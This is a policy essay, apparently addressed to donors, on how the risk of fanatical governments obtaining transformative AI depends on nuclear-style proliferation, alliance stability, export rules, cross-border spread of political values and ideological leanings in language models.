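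A state that has nuclear weapons doesn't need frontier AI to protect itself. North Korea could use a year-old model to watch its citizens and rely on its warheads to deter invasion. This would work until another country could find and destroy those warheads with near certainty, or intercept them in flight. AI might make this possible, and a small arsenal like North Korea's would be easier to eliminate than Russia's. But a leader would have to be very confident to try this, because one surviving warhead could destroy a city.

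Some attacks on other countries also remain possible with older AI. Software companies often publish a security fix in their code before users receive the update, and attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. The model was six or seven months behind the frontier in hacking, but attackers using it would only need to act before users updated their browsers. Better AI could help defenders shorten the delay before users update, if they use it.

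In the formula, fast diffusion raises q, the chance that a country obtains dangerous AI later. The relative harm it could then do, d, depends more on its chips and on whether it can deter intervention. For most countries, d is probably low, but it is higher for nuclear-armed states such as North Korea and Pakistan.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Nuclear weapons are a precedent for a dangerous technology spreading from the country that first built it. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. The Soviet bomb closely copied the design of the American plutonium bomb, which Soviet scientists had received from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the American programme, and other spies. Historians commonly estimate that the spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Soviet scientists still had to find uranium, build reactors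 and produce plutonium.

The United States was the only nuclear power for four years but never turned its monopoly into a decisive lead. In 1946 it had only about nine bombs, too few to be sure of defeating the Soviet Union, and its leaders were unwilling to start another war to prevent a Soviet bomb. By 1949 it had about 170, but by then the Soviet Union had tested its own. A country could also lose its lead in AI while it was still building the means to use that lead or deciding whether to use it.

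Nuclear technology later spread through a private network. The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a contractor to Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. He took designs for Urenco's centrifuges to Pakistan, which tested nuclear weapons in 1998. His network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya received a weapon design and thousands of centrifuge parts, but gave up its programme without getting close to a bomb.

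Even so, only nine countries have nuclear weapons more than eighty years after the first test. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there could be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. He was wrong partly because enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make. But Germany, Japan and South Korea could have built weapons long ago and chose not to, under a treaty that includes inspections and with American promises of protection. South Africa built six weapons and dismantled them. If AI spread the same way, few countries would ever have dangerous systems, and donors could largely ignore the rest.

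AI has already spread differently from nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union needed years of industrial work to turn the design Fuchs gave it into a bomb, whereas someone who downloads Kimi K3 has the finished model. Companies also compete to give models away or sell access to them, while no nuclear power has published the full plans of a working bomb. And most countries have little use for a bomb except to deter or threaten others, but every country has hospitals, schools and businesses that could use AI. A treaty that asked governments to give up AI would therefore ask them to give up far more than a treaty against nuclear weapons does.

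Chips are the closest equivalent to enriched uranium. A country can't easily make the best ones, and a few companies control essential steps in their production. But Nvidia alone sells millions of AI chips a year to ordinary customers. Inspectors can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, but they would struggle to tell whether the chips in a data centre were helping doctors or the secret police. Control over chips could keep the number of frontier developers small, much as control over uranium has kept the number of nuclear powers small, but it would do less to limit how many countries have AI that is a year or two old.

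AI differs from nuclear weapons in one way that favours concentrating on the leading countries. A nuclear bomb from 1950 could still destroy a city today, whatever weapons the other side has, but an old AI model may be useless against a country with much better AI, which could block cyberattacks and see through plans made with the old model. Better AI abroad would not protect people inside a fanatical state, whose government could ban them from having AI of their own.

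## How long today's alliances and governments are likely to last

A donor who sorts governments into friendly, hostile and fanatical in 2026 is forecasting what they will be like when transformative AI arrives, because that is when the sorting matters most. Such forecasts can fail quickly. Iran's label needed reassessing within weeks of being published, after Ali Khamenei died.

Suppose the right label for a country has a 3% chance of changing each year (an invented figure). The chance that it stays the same for n years is then 0.97ⁿ, which is 91% for three years, 74% for ten and 54% for twenty. A donor who thinks transformative AI is equally likely to be three or twenty years away should expect a 73% chance that the label will not have changed by then.

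The case for concentrating on the United States and China depends on both countries keeping their current labels. If each label has a 3% chance of changing each year, the probability that neither changes is 83% over three years and 30% over twenty. With ten countries, the probability that no label changes is only 40% even over three years. However, labels can also change back. If a country could only be friendly or hostile, and had the same 3% chance of switching each year, today's label would have a 65% chance of being right in twenty years, but only a 54% chance of having stayed the same throughout.

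Short timelines therefore favour today's map, but how strongly depends on the real rate of change.

### Estimating the real rate

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses the judgements of thousands of experts to divide 179 countries into 87 democracies and 92 autocracies. Six countries changed category in 2025, according to the campaign group Democracy Without Borders. Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Zambia became autocracies, while Guyana, Mongolia and Nigeria became democracies. That is a rate of 3.35% a year, close to the invented rate. But one year is a small sample, and some of these countries were so near the dividing line that a slight change in score reclassified them. A change of category is also weak evidence about fanaticism.

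Alliances change faster. Leeds and Savun (2006), in *Premature Alliance Termination*, studied 304 alliances between pairs of countries, all signed between 1816 and 1989. Of these, 260 had ended, after an average of 9.3 years. The other 44 were still in force at the end of 2001 or had been replaced by new treaties with the same main obligations.

Of the 260 alliances that ended, 75 ended because the allies agreed on different obligations, 47 because the treaty expired on schedule, and 33 because an outside power had ended a member's independence. In the other 105, a member broke the terms or pulled out early. The 260 alliances lasted about 2,400 years in total, so there were about 4.4 such violations per hundred years of alliance. The true rate is somewhat lower, since this calculation leaves out the years of the 44 alliances that had not ended.

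| What changes | Yearly rate | Survives 3 years | Survives 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented label | 3% | 91% | 54% |
| Democracy or autocracy, 2025 | 3.35% | 90% | 51% |
| Alliance, ended by violation | at most 4.4% | 87% | 41% |
| Alliance, ended for any reason | at most 10.8% | 71% | 10% |

The table assumes that the risk is the same every year. Bennett (1997), in *Testing alternative models of alliance duration, 1816-1984*, found that alliances seem more likely to dissolve the longer they last, which would make the twenty-year figures too optimistic. The main American alliances don't fit that pattern. The average alliance lasts about eleven years, but NATO and the American alliances with Japan and South Korea have lasted for decades (Wolford, *American Alliances and the Long Peace*). An average over two centuries probably overstates the risk that one of these will end in the next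 three years.

The reasons alliances end early are more worrying than their average lifespan. Leeds and Savun found that alliances were more likely to end early after a member became much stronger or weaker, changed its political system, faced less of a threat or found a new ally. Transformative AI could quickly make one ally far stronger than the others. Alliances might then change fastest just when it matters most which countries are allied.

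### Whether allies keep their promises

An alliance can also remain in force but fail when a member needs it. Early research suggested that countries joined their allies' wars only about a quarter of the time. In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000) checked what each treaty required, since many apply only to certain enemies or regions and some don't require fighting. On that basis, countries had honoured their commitments 74.5% of the time.

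The data behind that estimate ended with the Second World War. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, extended the data to 2003, and the figure fell to 50%. For defence alliances after 1945, it was about 14%. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, estimated that allies honoured about two thirds of the alliances tested by war over two hundred years. They also found that allies were less reliable after 1945, but a few closely related cases account for much of the drop.

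These figures probably make modern alliances look worse than they are. Storm (2023) points out in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, that wars between states tested only 19% of the defence alliances active between 1945 and 2003, compared with 53% in the earlier period. The data therefore leave out alliances that deterred every attacker. The usual method also counts a promise as broken unless the ally joins the war. In 1958 China shelled islands held by the government in Taiwan, and the United States sent warships, escorted supply convoys and provided missiles. The islands held out, but the data count this as an American violation because American forces did not join the fighting.

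It is unclear how any of this applies to AI. An ally should find it easier to keep a promise not to sell chips to a fanatical regime than a promise to go to war, because it would lose money rather than lives. But promises about chips are also easier to break in secret, as the smuggling into China shows.

### Two reversals in the 1970s

Iran changed sides because its government fell. The Shah was one of the United States' closest partners in the Middle East, and in the 1970s he bought 80 American F-14 fighters, then among the most advanced in the world. President Carter called Iran "an island of stability" on the last night of 1977. In August 1978 the CIA judged that Iran was not even in a pre-revolutionary situation. The Shah fled in January 1979, Ayatollah Khomeini returned from exile two weeks later, and in November students took the staff of the American embassy hostage.

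After Iran's 1979 revolution, the new rulers inherited nearly all of the shah's American-made F-14s and flew them for years in the war against Iraq. The United States had stopped supplying spare parts, so mechanics kept some planes flying by stripping others. A fanatical movement that took over a country full of American AI chips could likewise use what was already there, but its equipment would gradually fall behind.

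China moved closer to the United States without a change of government. Mao had signed an alliance with the Soviet Union in 1950, but the two countries quarrelled over ideology and leadership of the communist world, and in 1969 their soldiers fought on the border. The American and Chinese governments then cared more about opposing the Soviet Union than about their hostility to each other. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, flew secretly to Beijing in July 1971, and Nixon followed in February 1972, while the Cultural Revolution was still under way.

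The United States recognised the People's Republic in 1979 and ended its defence treaty with Taiwan a year later, after giving the notice the treaty required. After the revolution in Iran, the CIA lost its stations there for monitoring Soviet missile tests, and China agreed to host replacements. In the 1980s American companies sold China military helicopters and other equipment, until the US government stopped the sales after the Tiananmen Square massacre in 1989.

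Work against fanaticism inside Iran might have addressed the cause of the first reversal. It would have done little about the second, in which Mao's government gained a powerful new partner while its ideology stayed much the same. A donor therefore has to track the threats governments fear as well as their ideologies.

### Access to American chips since 2025

Rules about AI exports can change much faster than alliances. On 15 January 2025, five days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences to export certain advanced chips anywhere in the world and imposed the first American export controls on model weights, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump administration charts new path on AI export controls*. Close allies would have faced few limits, but dozens of other countries would have faced caps, including the United Arab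 Emirates and Poland, a NATO member.

The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have damaged US relations with the countries it placed in a second tier. The Emirates had been due to face tight limits, but became a favoured partner that same month with the plan for the Abu Dhabi campus, although the Emirati government had not changed.

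American policy on selling chips to China also changed in January 2026. Until then, officials refused by default to license the sale of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review. Sales of a chip to China may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers. Sellers must also list any remote users based in countries such as Iran, North Korea and Russia, because a Chinese data centre could rent its chips to users there over the internet.

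Permission to sell the H200 didn't guarantee that China would buy it. On the day of the announcement, Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, noted that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, had said China was rejecting the chip. The November 2026 limits on Chinese use of data centres abroad partly tightened American policy towards China again, within a year of its loosening.

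Leeds and Savun argue that a leader can easily reverse an agreement made without a legislature's approval. Export rules are also made without that approval, so they are likely to change more often than the alliances in the table.

Not all of the changes increase rivalry. In May 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026). If the protocol works, it could keep AI from fanatics better than either country could alone. But it has only been announced, and it wouldn't affect models that are already public.

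War can change access even if no rules change. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, the Gulf's main shipping route, could slow data centre expansion but probably wouldn't derail it.

### Europe and the middle powers

The United States and Europe have quarrelled before, over the Suez Crisis, Vietnam and the Iraq War, and NATO survived each time. The Martens Centre's *The End of the Atlantic Era* (2026) argues that the crisis of 2025–26 is different because the two sides now disagree about how the world works, not just about a particular policy. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on European allies that opposed his plan to acquire Greenland from Denmark, though he withdrew the threat within days. German doubts about whether the United States would defend Europe were already growing, according to Stars and Stripes (2025).

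A break between the United States and Europe would matter for AI because Europe depends on American chips and models. A Dutch government that no longer felt bound to follow American policy might also let ASML sell its most advanced chipmaking machines to China.

Middle powers, countries with influence but no hope of matching the United States or China, could respond by banding together. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, called for this at Davos in January 2026 and included AI among the areas for cooperation. Such a coalition could pool money for data centres and bargain collectively, for example by offering memory chips, lithography machines or electricity in return for guaranteed access to American models. A narrower version would cover only safety. GCSP describes a proposal by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, for governments to agree on which AI systems need testing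 before release and which accidents developers must report.

The more members a coalition has, the more likely it is to lose at least one. Suppose a coalition has five members and each has a 3% chance of leaving in any year. If it needs all five, its chance of lasting ten years is only 22%. If it can survive the loss of one member, that chance rises to 61%. A coalition that depends on a single supplier, such as the only maker of a vital machine, can't be protected this way.

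A successful coalition would spread control over AI across more governments, which would strengthen the case for donors to support work in more countries. A fanatical government in any member country could also gain access to the shared systems.

### How war gives technology to fanatics

Governments at war share weapons they would otherwise keep to themselves. In 1944 Germany gave Japan plans and sample engines for its jet and rocket planes. The Japanese submarine I-29 carried them as far as Singapore, where an officer took some of the drawings and flew ahead to Japan. An American submarine then sank the I-29 with the rest of the cargo. Japanese engineers used what they had to build a jet, the Kikka, which first flew eight days before Japan announced its surrender. Another submarine, the German U-234, set out for Japan in April 1945 with 560 kilograms of uranium oxide, but Germany surrendered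 while it was at sea and the crew gave themselves up to the US Navy.

Distance and enemy submarines stopped most of that help from arriving in time. AI models are easier to send. At one gigabit per second, a file the size of Kimi K3's weights would take about three and a half hours to transfer, but the chips to run it would still have to go by ship, truck or plane.

A government can arm fanatics without choosing them, as the United States did in Afghanistan in the 1980s. The CIA sent weapons through Pakistan's intelligence service, which chose the groups that received them. The Pakistani service favoured Gulbuddin Hekmatyar, a hardline Islamist whose forces later shelled Kabul. From 1986 the weapons included Stinger anti-aircraft missiles. After the Soviet army left, the CIA tried to buy back the unused missiles but recovered only some.

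Russia's war in Ukraine is producing similar exchanges. North Korea has sent Russia shells and thousands of soldiers, and has received air-defence equipment in return. Iran supplied attack drones and helped Russia make its own. Chinese companies sell Russia electronics and machine tools. A longer or wider war would give Russia and China more reason to offer AI in exchange for such help.

But these countries' support for each other has limits. The treaty that Russia and Iran signed in January 2025 contains no promise of mutual defence, and neither Russia nor China fought for Iran when Israel and the United States bombed it that June. China also has reasons not to want a neighbour like North Korea to have advanced AI that Beijing can't switch off. Iran and North Korea can already download Chinese open-weight models, so the transfers worth worrying about are chips and unreleased models.

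### Receiving AI without controlling it

Supporters of concentration can reply that an ally may use a system without controlling it. NATO has long handled nuclear weapons this way. The United States keeps nuclear bombs at air bases in several European countries, whose pilots would drop some of them in a war. American troops guard the bombs, and nobody can arm them without American codes. During the attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016, the government cut off power to Incirlik air base, where such bombs were widely believed to be stored, and arrested its Turkish commander. Neither the plotters nor the government gained a usable nuclear weapon.

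AI that runs on a company's own computers offers similar protection, because the company can close an account. Fanatics who took over an ally's government would probably lose the AI, so this kind of access adds little to the ally's q in the formula.

The reply is weaker when the ally has its own copy of the model. Armed forces are often unwilling to rely on a foreign company's computers in a war, so they may insist on running a model at home. Fanatics who then seized power would inherit it, as Khomeini's government inherited the F-14s. Even if the ally has only online access, the supplier has to be willing to cut it off, and may hesitate if it needs that ally against someone worse. Cutting off access also can't undo what the ally has already done with the model, such as drawing up a list of every dissident in the country.

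### Political change in the United States

The United States can change too. Nord and colleagues score countries from 0 to 1 on liberal democracy, which includes free elections, civil liberties and effective limits on the executive. The American score fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, and the country dropped from 20th to 51st place in 2025 alone. It lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over fifty years. The measure of Congress's power to check the president fell by a third in one year.

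These scores measure how power is organised, not how fanatical anyone is. But weaker limits on a president make the president's beliefs matter more. They also make American promises less predictable, since Leeds and Savun found that political change in a member country puts its alliances at risk.

The decline could reverse. Nord and colleagues found that scores for American elections had held steady, though the latest date from the 2024 vote. Brazil and Poland both turned back towards democracy after voters replaced their governments in 2022 and 2023, although Poland has not yet regained its 2015 level. The next American president takes office in January 2029, so even on a three-year timeline, who commands the army and writes the export rules could change. GCSP reports that in June 2026 Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the government up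 to 30 days' access to frontier models before release. A later president could also drop that scheme or try to make it compulsory.

This uncertainty can increase the expected value of working in the United States, because r, the chance of a fanatical takeover, is low there and can rise much more than it can fall. In the earlier examples, r was 0.05. Suppose instead that by the time decisive AI arrives, r is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.15. The average is then 0.085, and S for the United States rises from 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ with p and t unchanged. The same is true of any stable democracy, but in most of them p is so small that the increase hardly matters.

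## Whether political values spread across borders, and in which direction

Spillover between countries favours spreading effort more widely if fanatical ideas flow into the countries that build frontier AI, and concentrating on those countries if the ideas flow out. Ideas can flow both ways at once, so a donor needs to know roughly how large each flow is. Most of the research concerns democracy rather than fanaticism, because researchers can date elections and coups more easily than they can measure fanaticism.

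### Countries and their neighbours

Democracies cluster geographically. Gleditsch and Ward (2006), in *Diffusion and the International Context of Democratization*, found that since 1815 a country has had about a 75% chance of being a democracy if most of its neighbours are democracies, and a 14% chance if most are not.

Transitions to democracy also cluster among neighbouring countries. On average, an autocracy has less than a 1.5% chance of becoming a democracy in any one year. Gleditsch and Ward modelled data from 1875 to 1998, allowing for wealth and civil war. In their model, a typical autocracy's yearly chance rises above 10% once more than three quarters of its neighbours are democracies, and is higher still when a neighbour has just become one. A yearly chance of 10% amounts to 41% over five years, compared with 7% for a yearly chance of 1.5%.

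This pattern doesn't prove that countries influence each other, because neighbours often share a religion, a colonial past and trading partners, and the same shock can hit them all. In 1989 several communist governments in Eastern Europe fell within months. Poland's example encouraged Czechs and East Germans, but Mikhail Gorbachev had also stopped threatening all of them with Soviet troops. Gleditsch and Ward's results changed little when they left these countries out. *Diffusion is No Illusion* (Brinks and Coppedge, 2006) also found that countries tend to move towards their neighbours' type of government, even after many statistical corrections.

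*Diffusion or Confusion?* (2016) uses data on 125 autocracies from 1875 to 2004 and divides democratization into two steps. First, economic crises bring down dictatorships, which fall in clusters because crises often hit a whole region. Neighbours then influence whether a democracy or another dictatorship follows. *The Two-step Model of Clustered Democratization* (Houle and Kayser, 2019) cites research that found no evidence of pro-democracy protests spreading between countries, although many scholars had assumed that protests carry democracy across borders.

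*International Influence* (2022) reports that the spread of democracy between countries at first looks negligible, but that for some kinds of ties the effects grow quite large in the long run. If transformative AI arrives within a few years, most of those effects will come too late to influence who controls it.

Neighbouring countries probably affect politics in the United States less than in most countries. The United States has only two land neighbours, and its democracy is old. Gleditsch and Ward found that democracies become less likely to break down the longer they last. China has fourteen land neighbours, but its government works hard to keep foreign political ideas out.

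### Copying the winner

Powerful countries may have more influence than neighbours do. Seva Gunitsky argues in *From Shocks to Waves* (2014) that sudden shifts in power among the leading states produced the twentieth century's waves of democracy, fascism and communism. A rising power can impose its system by force, as the Soviet Union did in Eastern Europe after 1945, or promote it through trade and aid, as the United States did with the Marshall Plan. Foreigners may also copy what appears to work. Fascism gained admirers abroad in the 1930s, when Germany recovered quickly from the Depression while the United States struggled.

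Gunitsky's supplementary tables, *Robustness Checks*, allow a rough estimate of these effects on a democracy scale from −10 to 10. In one version, if the American share of the great powers' strength rises by an average of one percentage point a year for five years, other countries score about 0.12 points higher on average. The same rise for Nazi Germany is associated with a fall of 0.31 points, and for the Soviet Union, 0.24 points. These averages are small, but they can include a few countries that changed completely. The German result is also fragile, because it comes from only about 520 observations and is not statistically significant in a version that uses yearly changes.

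Political change within a country can also cause shifts in international power, rather than result from them. Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues (2019) discuss Gunitsky's later book on the subject in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22*. They point out that Soviet power collapsed partly because of political change inside the Soviet Union, and ask whether a slow shift in power, such as China's rise, would have the same effect as victory in a world war.

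Gunitsky describes partial or total reversal as a persistent pattern in democratic waves, and the Arab Spring is a recent example. Tunisian protesters drove out their president in January 2011, and within weeks mass protests began in Egypt, Libya, Yemen, Bahrain and Syria. Only Tunisia stayed democratic for long, and its president suspended parliament in 2021.

If Gunitsky is right, there is a strong case for focusing on the countries that build frontier AI. A decisive lead in AI would shift power more than any event in the twentieth century, and the leading country's politics could spread by force, trade or example. But the evidence is about systems of government, and a country might copy the leading country's elections or censorship without adopting its hatreds.

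China and Russia also deliberately try to spread their influence. The National Endowment for Democracy's *Testing the Limits* reports that their activities abroad, including security aid and state-run "civic" organisations, reach far more sectors than before. *Stabilizing Authoritarian Rule* (Cottiero and Haggard, 2022) explains how regional organisations dominated by autocracies can protect their members against democratic challengers. This is better evidence that governments help each other stay in power than that they change what foreigners believe.

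### Whether American attitudes spread

Decades of American films, television and social media have not made the world's values more alike. The World Values Survey has polled representative samples in many countries since 1981. Among the 76 countries surveyed at least twice by 2022, with about 406,000 respondents in total, national averages moved apart on 27 of 40 values. The spread between countries grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% on whether children should learn obedience. Between each country's first survey and its latest, the share of people naming obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

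Most of this divergence happened in the earlier rounds, as rich Western countries became more tolerant and many others did not. The link between living close together and holding similar values also roughly doubled in strength. That fits the idea that influence is mainly regional, but neighbours could also have changed together for shared reasons. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, found that rules about ordinary behaviour have generally loosened, so some change has been shared. Countries changing in the same direction can still diverge if some change faster.

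Comparing affective polarization (dislike and distrust of the opposing party's supporters) across countries is a more direct test of whether American hostility spreads abroad. *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2024) combined 149 surveys from twelve rich democracies over about four decades. It measured how much more warmly people felt towards their own party than towards others, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the United States this gap grew from 27 points in 1978 to 56 in 2020.

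| Mainly English-speaking | Points per decade | Other countries | Points per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +5.6 | Switzerland | +5.1 |
| Canada | +1.5 | France | +2.6 |
| New Zealand | +1.4 | Denmark | +2.1 |
| Australia | −0.5 | Japan | −0.3 |
| Britain | −1.1 | Norway | −1.5 |
| | | Sweden | −3.0 |
| | | Germany | −3.7 |

The average trend in hostility is almost the same in the four English-speaking countries other than the United States (0.3 points per decade) as in the seven remaining countries (0.2 points). If American hostility spread easily, the countries that share a language with the United States should have followed it more closely than the rest. Some of the individual trends are very uncertain, especially the Swiss one, which comes from only six surveys.

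After 2000, though, polarization rose in every country studied except Britain and Germany. This could reflect delayed American influence or changes that many countries went through at the same time. Boxell and colleagues found that polarization rose more where politicians had moved further apart and where the non-white share of the population had grown more. It didn't rise more where more people got their news online. With only twelve countries, none of these links is strong evidence of a cause.

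Disliking the other party is also a long way from fanaticism. Particular movements may cross borders even if average attitudes don't.

### How the Islamic State recruited abroad

The Islamic State (ISIS) began with a Jordanian, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi. He travelled to Afghanistan in 1989 to fight the Soviets but arrived after they had left. He stayed among the foreign volunteers and became close to Abu Muhammad al-Maqdisi, a preacher who taught that Arab rulers were apostates whom true Muslims must fight. The two later spent years together in a Jordanian prison, where Zarqawi gathered followers. After his release in 1999, he ran a training camp in Afghanistan, then moved to Iraq.

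The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 gave Abu Musab al-Zarqawi American troops to fight and a collapsing state to operate in. His group joined al-Qaeda in 2004 and attacked Shia civilians as well as foreign troops. American forces killed him in 2006, but the group survived. Its later leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, had spent part of 2004 in an American-run prison camp where militants met and made plans.

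Many of the foreigners joined through personal ties. In 2007, American soldiers near the Iraqi town of Sinjar captured the group's files on about 600 foreign recruits. More of them came from Derna, a Libyan town of roughly 100,000 people, than from Riyadh, a city of several million. If propaganda alone had drawn them, large cities should have supplied far more recruits than small towns.

When Syria's uprising turned into a civil war, Baghdadi sent men there from Iraq. In June 2014 his forces took the Iraqi city of Mosul and he declared a caliphate, which he said all Muslims had a duty to join. Supporters spread the message in many languages through tens of thousands of Twitter accounts, and recruits could fly to Turkey and cross a loosely guarded border into Syria. By the end of 2015, about 30,000 foreigners from more than eighty countries had joined ISIS or other extremist groups in Syria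 and Iraq. Around 6,000 were from Tunisia, the Arab Spring's one democratic success. The flow fell sharply once Turkey tightened its border and ISIS began losing territory.

By late 2015 only about 250 Americans had travelled to join ISIS or tried to, roughly one in 1.3 million, compared with one in 1,800 in Tunisia. ISIS affected American politics more by frightening people than by converting them. In November 2015 its members, several of whom had fought in Syria, killed 130 people in Paris. In December a couple in San Bernardino, California, killed 14, and one of them pledged loyalty online to the ISIS leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Five days later Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, called for a ban on Muslims entering the United States. As president, he suspended entry from seven mainly Muslim countries in January 2017. The attacks were only one influence on that policy, but they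 show how a foreign movement can affect a country that builds frontier AI, even where it has few followers.

A donor could use this history to argue for working either in the United States or in the places where the movement took root. Work in Jordanian prisons or Derna might have weakened the movement early. But a decision in Washington created the conditions in which it grew, and American companies ran the websites that carried its message.

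### Fanatical ideas that reached builder countries

Some violent ideas have entered the United States from other rich democracies. In 2011 the French writer Renaud Camus published *Le Grand Remplacement*, which claimed that elites were replacing white Europeans with immigrants. In March 2019 an Australian gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack on Facebook. He had titled his manifesto "The Great Replacement". That August, a man killed 23 people in El Paso, Texas, after posting a text that began by supporting the Christchurch gunman. In 2022 a gunman who had copied parts of the Christchurch manifesto killed ten Black people in Buffalo, New York.

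The idea spread from France, through an Australian in New Zealand, to Texas and New York. France, Australia and New Zealand would not rank high on a list of countries with many fanatics. The killers in Texas and New York might have found another justification, since white supremacy has a long history in the United States. But they named the Australian as their model and imitated his methods, which is stronger evidence of influence than a correlation between countries.

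China's governing ideology also came from abroad. Agents of the Communist International, the Soviet-led organisation for spreading revolution, helped to found the Chinese Communist Party in 1921, and two of them attended its first congress in Shanghai. The party took power under Mao in 1949. In 1921, Shanghai would have seemed a much less likely place than Moscow to find the future rulers of a nuclear power.

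### Political values in AI models

AI models give ideas a new way to cross borders, because a model's answers partly reflect its makers' choices. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) tested 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. They asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures, in up to six languages, which is closer to ordinary use than asking a model for its political opinions. They then asked the same model, in a new conversation, how positively the writer of each description seemed to view the person.

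The models' descriptions of political figures varied with both the language of the prompt and the maker of the model. American models prompted in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favourably than Chinese models prompted in Chinese did. The Chinese models described many Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably. This comparison changes the language and the maker together, so it exaggerates the effect of the maker alone. Models from the same country also differed. Google's model favoured progressive figures, while xAI's was more favourable to nationalists. Among Chinese models, Alibaba's appeared more international in outlook than Baidu's.

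On general moral questions, however, Chinese models resemble Americans. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave two questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models and compared the answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. The first questionnaire covered moral concerns such as loyalty and fairness, and the second asked whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified. All twenty models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the second questionnaire, the effect of a model's country of origin was about a tenth as large as this American tilt. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, reduced the tilt only slightly.

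These findings are compatible, because a model can share typical American views on divorce and still describe Chinese leaders more favorably than an American model would. The Chinese government requires Chinese companies' models to reflect socialist values, and checking what a model says about Hong Kong is easier than changing its views on every moral question. The American tilt may come from training text, much of which is in English, although Haslett and colleagues' experiments don't establish the cause.

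Users can also override some of these leanings. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025), two American models, a Chinese one and a Russian one judged historical disputes between countries. When researchers told them to answer as a Chinese patriot, all four favoured China in almost every comparison. A fanatical government could therefore give an ordinary model new instructions, or retrain an open-weight one, without needing a model made by fanatics.

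Many people outside China already use Chinese models. In the year to August 2025, new open models from Chinese developers made up about 17% of downloads on Hugging Face, slightly more than those from American developers. Microsoft estimated that in 2025 DeepSeek had about half the market for AI assistants in Belarus and Cuba and over 40% in Russia. Downloads are a poor measure of influence, since a company that uses a model to write software may never ask it about politics. None of these experiments tested whether people's beliefs changed. They also used models that are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

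If models shape beliefs, their influence spreads mainly from the two countries that build frontier models to the rest of the world. A few companies could then affect what people in Nigeria and Pakistan read about politics, so focusing on those companies' choices would be more efficient than running separate campaigns in each country.

### Where AI researchers come from

People also carry values into AI companies. According to one count, 47% of the researchers who wrote leading papers at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, in 2022 had first degrees from China and 18% had them from the United States. Among those working at American institutions, the shares were 38% and 37%. Of 100 leading Chinese-educated researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. When Meta announced its superintelligence team in 2025, all eleven researchers it named were immigrants, and seven were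 born in China.

A person's origin is weak evidence of their beliefs, so these figures are only weak evidence that education or politics in China affects American AI from inside. People who emigrate differ from those who stay, sometimes because they dislike the government they left, and years in another country can change their views.

The American atomic bomb programme shows that a person's origin can be a poor guide to their loyalty. Klaus Fuchs, who gave the design to the Soviet Union, was a German communist who had fled the Nazis. Hans Bethe, who led the division in which Fuchs worked, had also left Germany because of the Nazis, but he was loyal. Theodore Hall, who independently passed secrets to the Soviets, was born in New York. A programme that judged people by birthplace would have treated Fuchs and Bethe alike, missed Hall, and lost many of its best scientists.

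### How large the spillover could be

In the earlier invented example, a million dollars cut the risk of a fanatical takeover in the third country by a proportion of 0.0005. If 1% of that cut carried over to the United States, the overall risk would fall by 2.0 × 10⁻⁷. That equals the reduction the work achieved through the third country itself when only a decisive lead counted. The share carried over would have to be 19% to match work done directly in the United States, or about 4% if late adopters also count, with d at 0.1.

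Values can also spread outward from the United States, which strengthens the case for working there. If a tenth of the benefit of American work reached each of twenty countries like the third one, S for the United States, counting late adopters, would rise from 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.4 × 10⁻⁶. The third country would then need about 11% of its benefit to carry over.

Nobody has measured these percentages for fanaticism. For a distant country with few ties to the United States, even 1% seems too high. Americans made up less than 1% of people who joined or tried to join ISIS and similar groups, although that count leaves out the effects of fear. For the outward flow in ordinary times, 10% may also be too high, since American polarization apparently did little to polarize Canada or Britain over four decades. It could be too low if one country gained a decisive lead and others had to copy or obey it.

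The percentage probably depends more on the movement than on the country. A white-nationalist website in Europe with thousands of American readers could affect the United States more than a far larger militia whose members all live in one Nigerian state, though the militia is more dangerous to the people who live near it.

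## What work against fanaticism can achieve in each country

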